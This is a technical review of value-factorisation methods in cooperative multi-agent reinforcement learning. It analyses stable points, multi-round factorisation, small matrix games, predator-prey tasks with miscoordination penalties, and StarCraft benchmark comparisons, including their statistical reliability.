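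These theorems leave out much of what makes training hard. Wang and colleagues name exploration and optimisation as missing, and suggest studying poorly explored data and gradient-based training next. They excluded general partial observation because finding an optimal policy for an infinite-horizon Dec-POMDP is incomputable, so no algorithm can guarantee one. When they tested the prediction on fixed StarCraft data, they added the full state to each agent's observation to match the theory. IGM methods did better than VDN in that test.

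A network also needs more than positive probability to learn a large table. Wan and colleagues trained QTRAN, QPLEX and Weighted QMIX on random one-step games. In games with 216 and 20,736 joint actions, the methods' errors did not decrease within the training budget. *Towards Global Optimality in Cooperative MARL with the Transformation And Distillation Framework* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that various popular methods with decentralised policies reach suboptimal solutions even on toy tasks when trained with gradient descent.

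### Stable points

Tao and colleagues try to describe where a factored learner can end up from any starting point. Parts of the loss often depend on the current greedy joint action, even though no gradient flows through that dependence. For example, the behaviour policy collects most of its data near the greedy action, and the weighting in Weighted QMIX also depends on that action. When the greedy action changes, these parts of the loss change abruptly, and so does the direction of training.

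They therefore model learning as a sequence of steps. Each step fixes the current greedy joint action, builds the loss around it, minimises that loss, and finds the greedy joint action under the resulting utilities. A joint action is a *stable point* if this step can return the same joint action. It is *strongly stable* if every solution of the minimisation returns it, and *weakly stable* if only some do. Wan and colleagues had earlier applied a similar idea, the "self-transition node", to changes in the behaviour policy.

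A method can guarantee the best result from any start only if the optimal joint action is strongly stable and no other joint action is stable. Tao and colleagues show that three methods fail this test in different ways:

| Method | Is the optimal joint action stable? | Are others stable? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted QMIX | not always, whatever its weight α | sometimes |
| QPLEX | yes | sometimes |
| ResQ | only weakly | never |

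ResQ adds a correction that is zero or negative to a monotonic function, and switches the correction off at the current greedy joint action. The correction can hide large errors in the monotonic function. Suppose the agents have found the best joint action, worth 8. The monotonic function can give another joint action a value of 9, and a correction of −9 can bring the total down to that action's true value of 0. The loss is zero, but the agents choose actions using the utilities in the monotonic function, without the correction, so they switch away from the best joint action.

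QPLEX can fail despite the convergence theorem for the IGM class because the theorem assumes that each update finds the best fit in the whole class, where the error is zero. Training in small steps may not reach that fit. Suppose both agents' utilities favour B in the 8/−12 payoff table. In the simplified version of QPLEX that Tao and colleagues analyse, (B, B) must then have the highest value in the table. The network can match every payoff exactly except the 8 at (A, A). The best compromise gives both (A, A) and (B, B) a value of 4, for a total squared error of 32. As with QMIX, small steps can't reverse an agent's ranking of A and B, because they would have to pass through a point where its utilities for the two are equal. At that point, (A, B) has the same value as (B, B) although its payoff is −12, so the error is at least 205. In practice, QPLEX has learned this payoff table almost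 exactly, so it doesn't always get stuck.

This difference also affects the comparison between methods. Tao and colleagues use gradient descent to define the stable points of VDN-style mixers and look for points where QPLEX's gradients give no way to improve, but they assume that QMIX-style methods always find the best monotonic fit. This assumption favors QMIX, which doesn't always find that fit in training, as its failure on the 8/−12 payoff shows.

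### Removing poor stable points in rounds

Wan and colleagues tried to make the best joint action the only stable one. Their method, GVR, replaces the targets of joint actions that are worse than the current greedy one with a value slightly below the greedy value. They prove that the best joint action is then always stable. Making the others unstable requires giving better joint actions more weight, and this weight grows exponentially with the number of agents. It was about 660 in a four-agent example, so GVR instead stores good experiences separately and replays them more often.

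Tao and colleagues propose a different solution, *multi-round value factorisation* (MRVF). Instead of finding the best joint action at once, the agents repeatedly look for one that is better than their last choice. An unrestricted network estimates the joint Q. In the first round, a monotonic function fits those estimates directly. In each later round, its target is the improvement over the previous round's greedy joint action $\bar{\mathbf a}^{k-1}$, with negative values set to zero:

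$$\max\big\{\hat Q(\boldsymbol\tau,\mathbf a) - \hat Q(\boldsymbol\tau,\bar{\mathbf a}^{k-1}),\ 0\big\}$$

In the 8/−12 game, suppose the agents choose (B, B) in the first round, for a payoff of 0. In the second round, the target is 8 at (A, A) and 0 everywhere else, so the penalties are gone. This table is a scaled version of AND, which the monotonic form can represent exactly. The agents stop when a round brings no improvement and use the choice from the round before.

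Two theorems support the method. By the first, if every round strictly improves on the last, the agents reach the best joint action after finitely many rounds, since there are only finitely many joint actions. By the second, a joint action with the lowest target can't be a stable point under an ideal QMIX if exploration is rare enough. If it were, it would be the greedy joint action, and with so little exploration its fitted value would have to be close to its true value, the lowest in the table. No other fitted value could be higher, so the fit would underestimate every better joint action. Raising one of those fitted values to its true value would reduce the error, so the fit couldn't have been the best one.

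The second theorem requires *centralised* exploration, where a random draw replaces the whole joint action. If the agents explore separately, joint actions in which several agents deviate are far rarer than those in which only one does.

The two theorems leave a gap, because showing that a bad joint action is unstable doesn't show that the next one will be better. In the matching payoff, suppose the current greedy joint action is (A, B), which earns 0. With rare centralised exploration, the best monotonic fit gives (A, B) a value near 0 and the other three joint actions values near 2/3. The greedy joint action then becomes (B, A), which also earns 0, and the next refit leads back to (A, B). Neither joint action is stable, but the agents never improve. Training on a mixture of data from both would break the cycle, because the fit would have to be accurate at both mismatches.

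In experiments, MRVF did best where coordination was risky. Tao and colleagues generated random one-step games in which only a few joint actions have positive payoffs and a deviation by one agent greatly reduces the payoff. With three agents and five actions each, MRVF always found the best joint action, while QMIX got close to the smallest positive payoff. With five agents and five actions each, MRVF usually found the optimum, while the other methods rarely got a positive payoff. With five agents and eight actions each, where 8 of 32,768 joint actions have positive payoffs, MRVF also struggled but did better than the other methods. On the pursuit task, all the main methods did well without a penalty, and MRVF performed best at a penalty of 5. A version that used several rounds without clipping the targets did worse than MRVF in both settings, so the extra rounds alone don't explain the gain.

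The advantage was smaller on StarCraft, where MRVF was best or nearly best in six scenarios and QMIX in three. A single-round version of MRVF performed almost as well. Tao and colleagues attribute this to nearly monotonic payoffs, since one agent's action at one time step rarely changes the result much.

MRVF also needs more computation than QMIX, and its agents share information while acting. Each agent's network receives the whole team's choice from the previous round, and the joint network determines when the rounds stop. In most of the StarCraft scenarios, the joint network also receives the full state. QMIX's agents act only on their own histories, so part of MRVF's advantage may come from communication.

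## Controlled experiments on small games and pursuit tasks

When a full training run goes badly, the cause could be the function class, the data or the optimisation. One-move games with uniformly random data make these causes easier to separate, because there are no later states whose value must be estimated and what the agents have learned so far doesn't affect the data. Castellini and colleagues used such games to compare factored value functions in detail in 2019, and extended the work in *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

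### Six agents and one move

Each learner trained on 100,000 joint actions drawn uniformly at random, and every experiment had ten runs. The joint learner was a single network with one output per joint action. The factored learners had a separate network for each agent, pair or triple and added up their outputs. All the networks had one hidden layer of 16 units and the same learning rate.

The main games have six agents each:

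- *Dispersion* pays 3 if the team splits evenly between two actions, and less the more uneven the split is.
- *Platonia* pays 6 if exactly one agent sends a telegram, and 0 otherwise.
- *Climb* pays 6 if everyone chooses A, 3 if nobody does, and 0 otherwise.
- *Penalty* pays 6 if everyone chooses A or everyone chooses C, and 3 if everyone chooses B. If only some agents choose B, it pays 0. If nobody chooses B and the team mixes A and C, it costs 6.
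- *Aloha* has six islands in a 2-by-3 grid. A broadcast earns 2 if no neighbouring island broadcasts, and −1 otherwise.
- *Firefighting* has seven houses in a row with an agent between each pair of neighbouring houses. Each agent sees which of its two houses are burning and goes to one of them. A burning house earns 2 with one firefighter and 3 with two.

The next table shows how much reward the team loses if it picks the joint action with the highest learned value. The Firefighting figures are totals over all 128 patterns of fires.

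| Game | Best reward | Joint | Additive | All pairs | All triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | 3 | 0 | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Platonia | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Climb | 6 | 2.7 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Penalty | 6 | 0.9 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Aloha | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Firefighting | 1,023 | 61.6 | 26.2 | 0 | 0 |

Factoring had no overall advantage in these games. The joint learner beat the factored learner that uses every pair of agents in two games, lost to it in two and tied in two. The joint learner also beat the additive learner, which corresponds to VDN, in every game except Firefighting.

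In Dispersion, the joint learner ranked all 64 joint actions correctly. The additive learner placed about 5 of the 20 best joint actions in its top 20, while a random ranking would place 6.25 on average. It had learned nothing useful about the game, because each agent's actions are equally good on average. Learning values for pairs of agents fixes this, and not all 15 pairs are needed. With the agents divided at random into three separate pairs, the learner lost no reward, since the team is evenly split when every pair splits. With two separate triples, it lost 0.6 on average, because a triple can split no more evenly than two to one, and if both triples have the same majority action, the team splits four to two.

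In Platonia, the factored learners in the table ranked 62 of the 64 joint actions correctly. Their one mistake was to rank "nobody sends" first, so they received no reward. Under random play, an agent's average reward is 0.94 if it stays idle and 0.19 if it sends the telegram, so every agent learns to stay idle. The additive learner fails in the same way in Aloha. Broadcasting usually causes interference when the neighbours act at random, so all the islands stay silent.

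The additive learner did better in Firefighting because it fails only when neighbouring houses burn. It assigns a trip to any burning house in the middle of the row 1.5 points more than a trip to one that isn't burning, a compromise between 2 points for arriving alone and 1 for joining a colleague. An agent between two such burning houses is therefore indifferent between them, and may join a colleague while another house burns unattended.

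Castellini and colleagues also trained each agent's network to predict the team reward on its own, as independent Q-learners do. These predictions were much worse than the additive learner's, with a mean squared error of 3.55 rather than 0.16 in Firefighting, but the decisions were about equally good. Independent learners lost 27.8 in Firefighting, and exactly as much as the additive learner in Platonia, Climb, Penalty and Aloha. This agrees with the analysis of a single update, in which both methods rank an agent's actions by their average payoff.

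### The factored networks had reached their limits

A fit can be bad because the function class contains no better one or because training failed to find it. For these games, we can tell which by calculating the best possible fit. Under uniform sampling, we can calculate the best additive fit from the average payoff of each action, and the best pairwise fit from the average payoff of each pair of actions. In Dispersion, for example, both actions have the same average payoff, so the best additive function is a constant, 2.06, and its mean squared error is the variance of the payoffs, 0.62.

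The next table gives the smallest possible mean squared error for each form, followed by the error that the trained networks reached:

| Game | Additive | All pairs | All triples | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | 0.62 / 0.62 | 0.09 / 0.09 | 0.09 / 0.09 | 0 / 0.00 |
| Platonia | 2.21 / 2.22 | 1.69 / 1.69 | 1.69 / 1.69 | 0 / 0.00 |
| Climb | 0.58 / 0.58 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.16 / 0.17 | 0 / 0.17 |
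| Penalty | 2.18 / 2.18 | 1.29 / 1.29 | 0.52 / 0.54 | 0 / 1.60 |
| Aloha | 4.78 / 4.78 | 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.07 / 0.07 | 0 / 1.13 |
| Firefighting | 0.16 / 0.16 | 0 / 0.00 | 0 / 0.00 | 0 / 1.29 |

The additive and pairwise networks almost exactly reach the lowest error their factorizations allow, so more data or longer training would not have helped them. The joint network can represent the values exactly, so all of its error comes from training.

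The size of the error is a poor predictor of how good the decisions are. In Penalty, the joint network had a larger error than the networks factored over pairs or triples of agents, but it lost the least reward. In a sparse version of Dispersion, which gives a reward of 3 for an even split and nothing otherwise, the pairwise error was 15 times as large as in the ordinary game, but the learner ranked every joint action correctly.

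### Why the joint network fell short

The obvious explanation is a lack of data. On average, the joint network trained on each joint action about 1,560 times in the games with 64 joint actions, 137 times in Climb and Penalty, and 12 times in Firefighting, which has 8,192 combinations of actions and fires.

The payoffs contain no noise, so one observation of each entry is enough. A plain table that recorded every observed payoff would have learned all six games. Even in Firefighting, 100,000 uniform samples have only about a 4% chance of missing at least one entry. The joint network therefore had enough data but failed to learn the payoffs from it.

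The likely reason is how gradient training spreads its updates. Training on a joint action in Climb corrects one of the joint network's 729 outputs. An additive learner corrects one of three outputs for every agent, and a pairwise learner corrects one of nine for every pair. At the same learning rate, the joint network's outputs change much more slowly. In Climb, it typically missed the best payoff by more than 4 points, and its average loss of 2.7 suggests that it found the best joint action in one run out of ten.

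The slow start is easiest to see in Dispersion with twelve agents, which has 4,096 joint actions. After 100,000 samples, the joint network finished with a mean squared error of 19.5. A network that output zero everywhere would score 22.8, and one that output the average payoff everywhere would score 1.17, so the joint network had barely improved on its starting point and had not even learned the average payoff. The pairwise learner reached its error limit of 0.17 and identified all 924 best joint actions.

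Every learner used the same settings, which kept the comparison simple, but a learning rate that suits a network with three outputs may not suit one with thousands. Castellini and colleagues report that the joint network eventually learned six-agent Firefighting accurately, after much longer training than the factored learners needed. The experiments show that factored networks learn faster under equal settings, but not how much of the gap a better-tuned joint network would close.

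The nine-agent version of Firefighting has 524,288 entries, so 100,000 samples can cover at most 19% of them. Tuning therefore could not have prevented the joint learner's failure. It lost 3,808 points in total, close to the roughly 3,840 that random play would lose. The additive learner lost 319 points and the pairwise learner lost none. The pairwise form fits this game exactly because at most two agents can reach any house and the reward is a sum over houses. This lets it predict combinations that never appeared in the data.

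### Why pairs solved Climb and triples did not

In Climb, the triples led to the wrong joint action, even though they had a smaller error than the pairs. This is unexpected because every sum over pairs is also a sum over triples, so triples should do at least as well.

The payoff depends only on how many agents choose A. By the polynomial result proved earlier, the best pairwise fit must therefore be a quadratic in that number, and the best fit with triples a cubic:

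| Agents choosing A | Joint actions | Payoff | Best fit, pairs | Best fit, triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 3 | 2.12 | 2.62 |
| 1 | 192 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 240 | 0 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 3 | 160 | 0 | −0.32 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 60 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 12 | 0 | 1.38 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 3.23 | −0.72 |

The quadratic has to be high when no agents choose A and low in the middle, where most of the joint actions are. It therefore rises again at the other end and gives the best joint action the highest value. The cubic can bend once more, so it stays much closer to zero when five agents choose A and then drops below zero at six. This drop adds little to the total error because it affects only one joint action out of 729. Castellini and colleagues similarly suspected that larger groups make the other values more accurate but the best one less accurate.

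At this point the trained triples had a squared error of 70.8, which corresponds to a value of about −2.4, even worse than the −0.72 in the table. So training had not quite finished, but finishing it would not have changed the decision.

The pairwise learner succeeded largely because its function class happens to favour the right joint action, not because it learned that coordinating on A was worthwhile. Under uniform data, the best pairwise fit ranks everyone choosing A first even if the payoff for that joint action is cut to zero and the rest of the game is unchanged. The fitted values are then 2.63 for that joint action and 2.04 for avoiding A. The best fit with triples ranks it first only if its payoff exceeds 16, and the best additive fit only if its payoff exceeds 96.

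The same paper tested groups of four and five on the two games that small groups could not solve. In Platonia, only the learners with groups of five reconstructed the payoffs well. They can't represent the payoffs exactly, but their best possible fit is close, with 5.44 for joint actions with a single sender and values between −0.56 and 0.56 for all others. In Penalty, groups of five still failed. The best possible fit would assign 4.93 to the two best joint actions, which would lead to one of them being selected, but the trained networks gave them only small positive values and ranked the safe action, B, higher. Each of these networks has 243 outputs, one for every combination of five agents' actions. With groups this large, factored learners train slowly, as the joint network does.

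Uniform sampling also removes the feedback between the agents' preferences and the data they learn from. Castellini and colleagues tried sampling joint actions with higher estimated values more often, but only on six-agent Dispersion, where the results barely changed. Studying the effect of feedback in a harder setting requires tasks in which the agents collect their own data.

### Hunting with a penalty for attacking alone

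Böhmer and colleagues designed a pursuit task to provoke relative overgeneralisation. Eight predators hunt eight prey on a 10-by-10 grid, and each sees only the 5-by-5 area around it. A predator can move in four directions, stay still or try to catch an adjacent prey. If two predators beside a prey try to catch it at the same time, the team earns 10, and the prey and both predators leave the grid. If only one tries, the team receives a penalty. Since each capture removes two predators, the best possible return is 40.

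The experiment compared VDN with a *deep coordination graph*, which uses the pairwise form with every pair of agents. A single neural network computes the term for each pair from the two agents' histories. Both methods did equally well without a penalty, but VDN became unreliable at penalties of 1 and 1.25 and failed completely at 1.5, while the deep coordination graph kept finding near-optimal policies.

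The threshold calculation from the previous section predicts this decline. A predator can't move into the prey's cell, so beside a prey it has at most five available actions, not the six assumed there. If it favours another action, it attempts a capture with probability ε/5 or slightly more. With two predators, capturing then stays attractive to an additive learner only while ε is above about 0.42 for a penalty of 1, 0.58 for 1.5 and 0.71 for 2. A larger penalty therefore leaves the agents less time to discover cooperation before exploration falls too low.

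At a penalty of 2, VDN, QMIX and independent Q-learning all ended with a return of 0 because their predators had learned to leave the prey alone. QTRAN, which estimates the joint Q without a factored form, learned the task but needed more samples than the deep coordination graph.

When Böhmer and colleagues gave every pair of agents its own network, the method kept its pairwise structure but learned very slowly. With eight agents there are 28 pairs, and a shared network learns from the experience of all of them instead of just one. Part of the factored method's advantage over less restricted learners therefore comes from sharing parameters, which factoring allows but does not guarantee. Approximating each pair's six-by-six payoff table with a few products of single-agent functions sped up learning further.

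The choice of pairs also mattered. With all 28 pairs, all eight runs succeeded. When the pairs formed a ring, a line or a star, some runs found near-optimal policies and others ended with a return of 0. Perhaps the early captures in the failed runs were made by predators that had no shared term, and the agents learned to avoid capturing before a connected pair had experienced the reward.

A deep coordination graph also lets agents communicate while acting, which the other methods don't allow. Böhmer and colleagues isolated this advantage in a second task, where one predator can catch a prey alone. A coin toss at every step decides whether the reward for a catch is 1 or -1, and only an agent near a certain corner can see the result. VDN, QMIX, QTRAN and independent learners had to herd the prey towards that corner. With the deep coordination graph, one agent could watch the corner while the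 others hunted elsewhere, and the team came close to the best possible return. A better value function could not give agents this information without communication.

### Weighting and exploration

Agents can solve the task with the lone-capture penalty without communicating, though. Rashid and colleagues ran it with a penalty of 2 for their Weighted QMIX paper, and both versions of their method solved it faster than QTRAN did. In both versions the agents act independently, as in ordinary QMIX.

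Three methods with less restricted value functions failed in the same experiment. MADDPG and MASAC, actor-critic methods that train each agent's policy with a critic that takes all the agents' actions as input, never learned to earn a positive return, like QMIX. QPLEX also failed, although it can represent every function in the IGM class. Being able to represent the value of a joint capture therefore isn't enough, and Rashid and colleagues take QPLEX's failure as a sign that it has difficulty learning certain value functions.

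A richer function class than QMIX's may not be necessary either, at least at this penalty. The *QPLEX* paper repeats the comparison with ε falling from 1 to 0.05 over a million steps, instead of the 50,000 common on StarCraft. Both QPLEX and QMIX then solved the task, although QPLEX needed fewer samples. QMIX's function class was the same as before, so the class alone can't explain its earlier failure.

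A calculation for two predators beside a prey, with five available actions each and later rewards ignored, supports this. At a penalty of 2, a monotonic fit to uniformly random data has a total squared error of 21 if both agents rank capturing first and 128 if both rank it last. The additive fit also favours capturing, because random agents attempt it with probability 1/5, above the threshold of 1/7. Both forms would therefore lead the predators to capture if exploration stayed high for long enough.

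At a penalty of 5, random play falls below the additive threshold, but the monotonic fit still has a smaller error when it ranks capturing first (133 rather than 200). Yet in the experiments by Tao and colleagues described earlier, QMIX failed at this penalty even with full exploration throughout training. Training also failed to find a better monotonic fit that existed in the 8/−12 game.

Other comparisons agree that stronger penalties make the task harder, but differ on which methods survive:

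- *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tests penalties from 0 to 5. Weighted QMIX copes only with moderate ones, and the results of ResQ fluctuate widely.
- *ReMIX* (2023) compares methods in four versions of the task with eight predators. QMIX and most of the others settle on policies with limited coordination.
- *Potentially Optimal Joint Actions Recognition for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests three penalties and finds that only its own method, POW-QMIX, learns to cooperate consistently at all of them.

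In each case, the paper's own method performs best. The exploration schedule alone can turn QMIX's failure into success, so comparisons of rankings across papers mean little unless the schedules match. The failure of VDN and QMIX under strong penalties is more trustworthy, because several groups found it and the threshold calculation explains it.

*Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a result that seems to contradict this, but the penalty in its task is unknown. QMIX scored 40 on a predator-prey task named Discrete PP, which would be a perfect score in the task of Böhmer and colleagues. A perfect team never attacks alone, so it would score 40 whatever the penalty was, and the score therefore doesn't show whether there was one. VDN scored 39 on Discrete PP but failed completely at a penalty of 1.5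 in the experiments of Böhmer and colleagues, so Discrete PP probably has a mild penalty or none, unless long exploration made the difference. Without a known penalty, QMIX's score is not evidence that it overcomes relative overgeneralisation.

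## Benchmark comparisons

Researchers designed most of the games and pursuit tasks above to expose a particular failure. Benchmarks are larger tasks that many groups share, and the most popular one for cooperative teams is SMAC, the set of StarCraft battles. A benchmark comparison tests factoring itself only if it compares a factored learner with an unfactored one. QMIX and QPLEX both give each agent its own utility, so comparing them tests how tightly to restrict the mixing of those utilities. Comparing QMIX with agents that learn no joint value tests whether the team needs a joint value.

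### Unfactored learners in teams of two

Sunehag and colleagues tested an unfactored learner alongside VDN when they introduced it. Pairs of agents moved through small mazes, each seeing a window of five by five squares. In Switch, they had to pass each other to reach opposite ends of the map. In Fetch, they carried objects back to a drop point. In Checkers, one agent had to clear lemons out of the way and leave the apples to its partner, because the team earned 10 points for an apple if the partner ate it and 1 point otherwise. Switch and Fetch had three maps each and Checkers had one, for a total of seven tasks. They ran each method ten times on each task, for 50,000 episodes per run.

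The additive learners did far better on average than the unfactored learner, which saw both windows and had one output for each of the 64 joint actions. With so few joint actions, exponential growth in their number can't be the main reason for the gap. A badly chosen learning rate may have hurt the joint network in the one-move games, but it is an unlikely explanation here, because Sunehag and colleagues report that tuning the rate separately for each method made no dramatic difference.

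VDN differs from the unfactored learner in two ways. It adds up utilities, and it computes each utility from only one agent's window. A third design in the same experiments separates these effects by processing both windows together, like the unfactored learner, but with additive outputs. On average, it performed better than the unfactored learner and worse than the additive learners with separate windows. So factoring the outputs helped even when the inputs stayed the same, and smaller inputs helped further.

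Factoring alone didn't solve every task. In Fetch with a single corridor, an additive learner with a separate network for each agent still left one agent idle. Sharing one network between the agents and adding each agent's ID to its input solved the task perfectly. In Checkers, sharing the network caused problems because one agent's rewards are ten times as large as the other's.

### Unfactored critics in larger teams

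A learner with one output per joint action could not be built for 27 agents, so it is a poor baseline for large teams. Actor-critic methods avoid this problem because their critic takes the joint action as an input and returns a single value. *FACMAC* (Peng, Rashid and colleagues, 2020) uses such critics to compare factored and unfactored methods in teams of up to 27 agents. The unfactored baseline is MADDPG, whose critic is a single network that takes all the agents' observations and actions. FACMAC's critic combines one utility per agent through a monotonic mixing network. In both methods, separate policy networks choose the actions.

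FACMAC did significantly better in all the continuous tasks and on four of the six StarCraft maps, and about equally well on the other two. The gap tended to widen with the size of the team:

| Task | Agents | MADDPG compared with FACMAC |
|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey | 3 | significantly lower return |
| Predator-prey | 6 and 9 | poor return, with predators mostly chasing one another |
| Swimming robot | 10 | largest gap of the three robot tasks |
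| 2c_vs_64zg (StarCraft) | 2 | much lower win rate, which varied more between runs |
| MMM2 (StarCraft) | 10 | learned nothing useful |
| 27m_vs_30m (StarCraft) | 27 | learned nothing useful |

Team size isn't the only factor that affects the gap. The map 2c_vs_64zg has just two agents, but each can attack any of 64 enemies, and the gap there was the third largest, behind MMM2 and 27m_vs_30m but ahead of bane_vs_bane, which has 24 agents. In the predator-prey task, the number of prey also changed with the number of predators.

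FACMAC also differs from MADDPG in how it updates its policies. MADDPG adjusts each agent's action separately, taking its partners' actions from old data, whereas FACMAC adjusts all the actions together, using what the current policies would do. To separate the effects of the two changes, Peng and colleagues trained FACMAC's critic with MADDPG's update, and it still clearly beat MADDPG on 2c_vs_64zg and MMM2. They also trained the unfactored critic with FACMAC's update, which helped considerably on 2c_vs_64zg, but on MMM2 the team still learned nothing useful. The factored critic therefore accounts for most of FACMAC's advantage on MMM2.

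With the new update, the factored critic did better in a ten-agent battle, but the unfactored critic did better in a small two-agent game that requires close coordination. In the game, each agent chooses a number, and the reward rises only along a narrow path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), with small punishments everywhere else. The unfactored critic reliably led the agents to the best policy, while FACMAC, which used the same update with a monotonic critic, got stuck at a worse one.

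Peng and colleagues suggest that MADDPG performs poorly with large teams because its critic receives all the observations as one long vector, while each of FACMAC's utilities receives only one agent's observations. If they are right, a better network design might improve an unfactored critic without adding utilities.

LICA, another unfactored critic, takes the state and every agent's action probabilities, and has no utilities. The later paper *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives it an average score of 29.2%, against 94.9% for QMIX. But to make the networks similar in size, the paper cut LICA's critic from about 29.7 million parameters to 389,000. It also trained LICA on 10 million samples, rather than the 64 million used for LICA's original results. The low score may reflect these changes as much as the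 lack of factoring.

### Choosing actions one agent at a time

An unfactored learner can also avoid enumerating all joint actions by having the agents choose in turn. *ACE* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) turns each time step into a sequence of decisions in which every agent knows what the agents before it have chosen. The network estimates the value of the state together with the actions chosen so far. Until the last agent has chosen, the target is the value after the next agent's best choice. Once the last agent has chosen, the target is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

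The 8/−12 game shows why this helps. Ignoring discounting, agent 1's action A is worth 8, because agent 2 can see it and answer with A, while action B is worth 0. Agent 1 therefore chooses A, even if agent 2 has mostly played badly so far. VDN instead ranks A by its average payoff over agent 2's past behaviour, which is −5.33 under random play. Finding the best joint action for eight agents with six actions each also takes 48 evaluations instead of 1,679,616.

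ACE did better than factored learners even with a team of two. In a pursuit game, two spiders had to trap a fly that avoids them, and Li and colleagues compared how many steps each method needed beyond the optimum:

| Grid | VDN | QMIX | QTRAN | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| 7 × 7 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 1.02 | 0.07 |

On the larger grid, ACE needed about 1.0 million samples to catch the fly within ten steps every time, and the factored methods needed 1.7 to 2.0 million.

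On SMAC, ACE won 100% of test battles on almost all of the eight hard maps tested, with five runs per map. It beat a carefully tuned QMIX and a version of MAPPO, a policy-gradient method. Its advantage was larger in two scenarios from Google Research Football, a simulated football game where the team scores only by finishing an attack. In these scenarios, ACE was compared with versions of QMIX and QPLEX that had an added method to encourage agents to behave differently from one another.

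ACE's agents see what every unit sees and know their partners' choices, which gives them two advantages over ordinary factored learners that are unrelated to ACE's value function. Li and colleagues removed the first by also training the StarCraft baselines on the combined observations, which sometimes made them worse. To test the second, they trained a separate utility for each agent from its own observations alone. The target for each action was its value when all the partners play their part in the best joint action. In the 8/−12 game this target is 8 for A and −12 for B, so each agent would choose A without knowing its partner's choice. Agents trained this way did nearly as well as ACE, which suggests that communication while acting isn't the main source of ACE's advantage.

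Part of ACE's gain comes from its network design. ACE represents each unit separately and adds the effects of the actions that target it, which suits battles where several agents attack the same enemy. Without this feature, ACE did worse but remained far ahead of QMIX on the two maps tested. Its network still differed from QMIX's, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the value function.

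In *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (2026), predators that chose the best joint action from a plain table of learned values did better on a 5-by-5 grid with fast prey, but were slower on an 8-by-8 grid. The paper suggests, but does not directly test, that the team had tried too few joint actions on the larger grid. Untried joint actions have the highest values in the table, so the predators often choose one whose true value they have never learned.

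### Less restricted factored learners under similar tuning

Many papers report that a less restricted method beats QMIX on SMAC, but their results often conflict with those of other papers. QPLEX and the actor-critic method DOP each beat QMIX in the papers that introduced them, but Peng and colleagues found that both did worse than QMIX. Research groups also used different versions of StarCraft II, and scores aren't comparable across versions.

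Tuning has a larger effect than most of the reported differences between algorithms. *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks* raised QMIX's win rate from 0% to 100% on the map corridor without changing its function class. Most of that gain came from replacing the RMSProp optimiser with Adam while collecting data from eight games in parallel. On three other difficult maps, tuning raised the win rate from 0% to 93%, from 3% to 93% and from 56% to 100%. Reducing the exploration rate ε over 500,000 steps instead of 100,000 raised the win rate on 6h_vs_8z by 38 percentage points, but training collapsed when the schedule was extended to a million steps.

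The paper then compared QMIX with other methods under similar settings. The next table includes Qatten, a variant of QMIX that uses an attention mechanism to weight the utilities. Each figure is the median win rate over five runs, in percent. The table omits four maps on which all five methods tied, at 90% on 5m_vs_6m and 100% on the other three.

| Map | QMIX | Qatten | QPLEX | VDN | Weighted QMIX |
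|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m_vs_9m | 100 | 100 | 95 | 100 | 95 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 75 | 62 | 68 | 43 | 56 |
| corridor | 100 | 100 | 96 | 98 | 96 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 84 | 82 | 78 | 87 | 75 |
| MMM2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 96 |
| Published average | 94.9 | 92.7 | 92.5 | 91.2 | 90.5 |
| Average of all nine maps | 94.3 | 92.7 | 91.9 | 90.4 | 89.8 |
| The same without 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 96.8 | 96.5 | 94.9 | 96.4 | 94.0 |

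The published averages also include the predator-prey task Discrete PP for every method except Qatten, which has no score on it. Leaving that task out lowers the other four averages slightly but doesn't change the order.

The map 3s5z_vs_3s6z accounts for 32 of the 35 percentage points by which QMIX leads VDN in total over the nine maps. Without it, VDN trails QMIX by 0.4 points on average and moves ahead of QPLEX. This map was also one of the two that the paper used to choose settings, but VDN and Weighted QMIX were given QMIX's settings. QMIX gained 18 points on this map when its network was made wider, more than its lead over Qatten or QPLEX.

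Five runs are too few to rank methods this close together. Researchers usually score a SMAC run on 32 test battles. If a team's true win rate is 75%, the score from 32 battles has a standard error of 7.7 points. The median of five such scores has a standard error of about 4 points, and the difference between two such medians has a standard error of about 6. Luck in the test battles could therefore easily produce QMIX's 7-point lead over QPLEX on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, even before counting differences between training runs. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022) recommends 95% confidence intervals and a final evaluation of the best policy on ten times as many episodes. With 320 battles, the standard error for one run would fall to 2.4 points.

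Neither QPLEX nor Weighted QMIX beat QMIX on any of the nine maps, so their larger function classes seem to have brought no visible benefit under these settings. *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks* argues further that performance falls steadily as the monotonicity constraint weakens. VDN is an exception, since it has the strongest constraint but scores below QMIX. LICA, the example with no constraint, also differs from QMIX in its learning algorithm. The ablation experiments in the next section are a cleaner test because they remove the constraint within a single algorithm.

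### Heavy exploration and fixed data

Less restricted methods have a clearer advantage when much of the training data comes from poor joint actions. In their Weighted QMIX paper, Rashid and colleagues reduced ε over a million steps instead of the usual 50,000 on 3s5z and 5m_vs_6m, which are easier than most of the maps above. Both versions of Weighted QMIX significantly outperformed QMIX and the other baselines. On bane_vs_bane, Weighted QMIX, unlike QMIX, learned to win under either schedule.

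This agrees with the earlier analysis of weighting, since heavy exploration fills the data with bad joint actions and Weighted QMIX reduces their influence.

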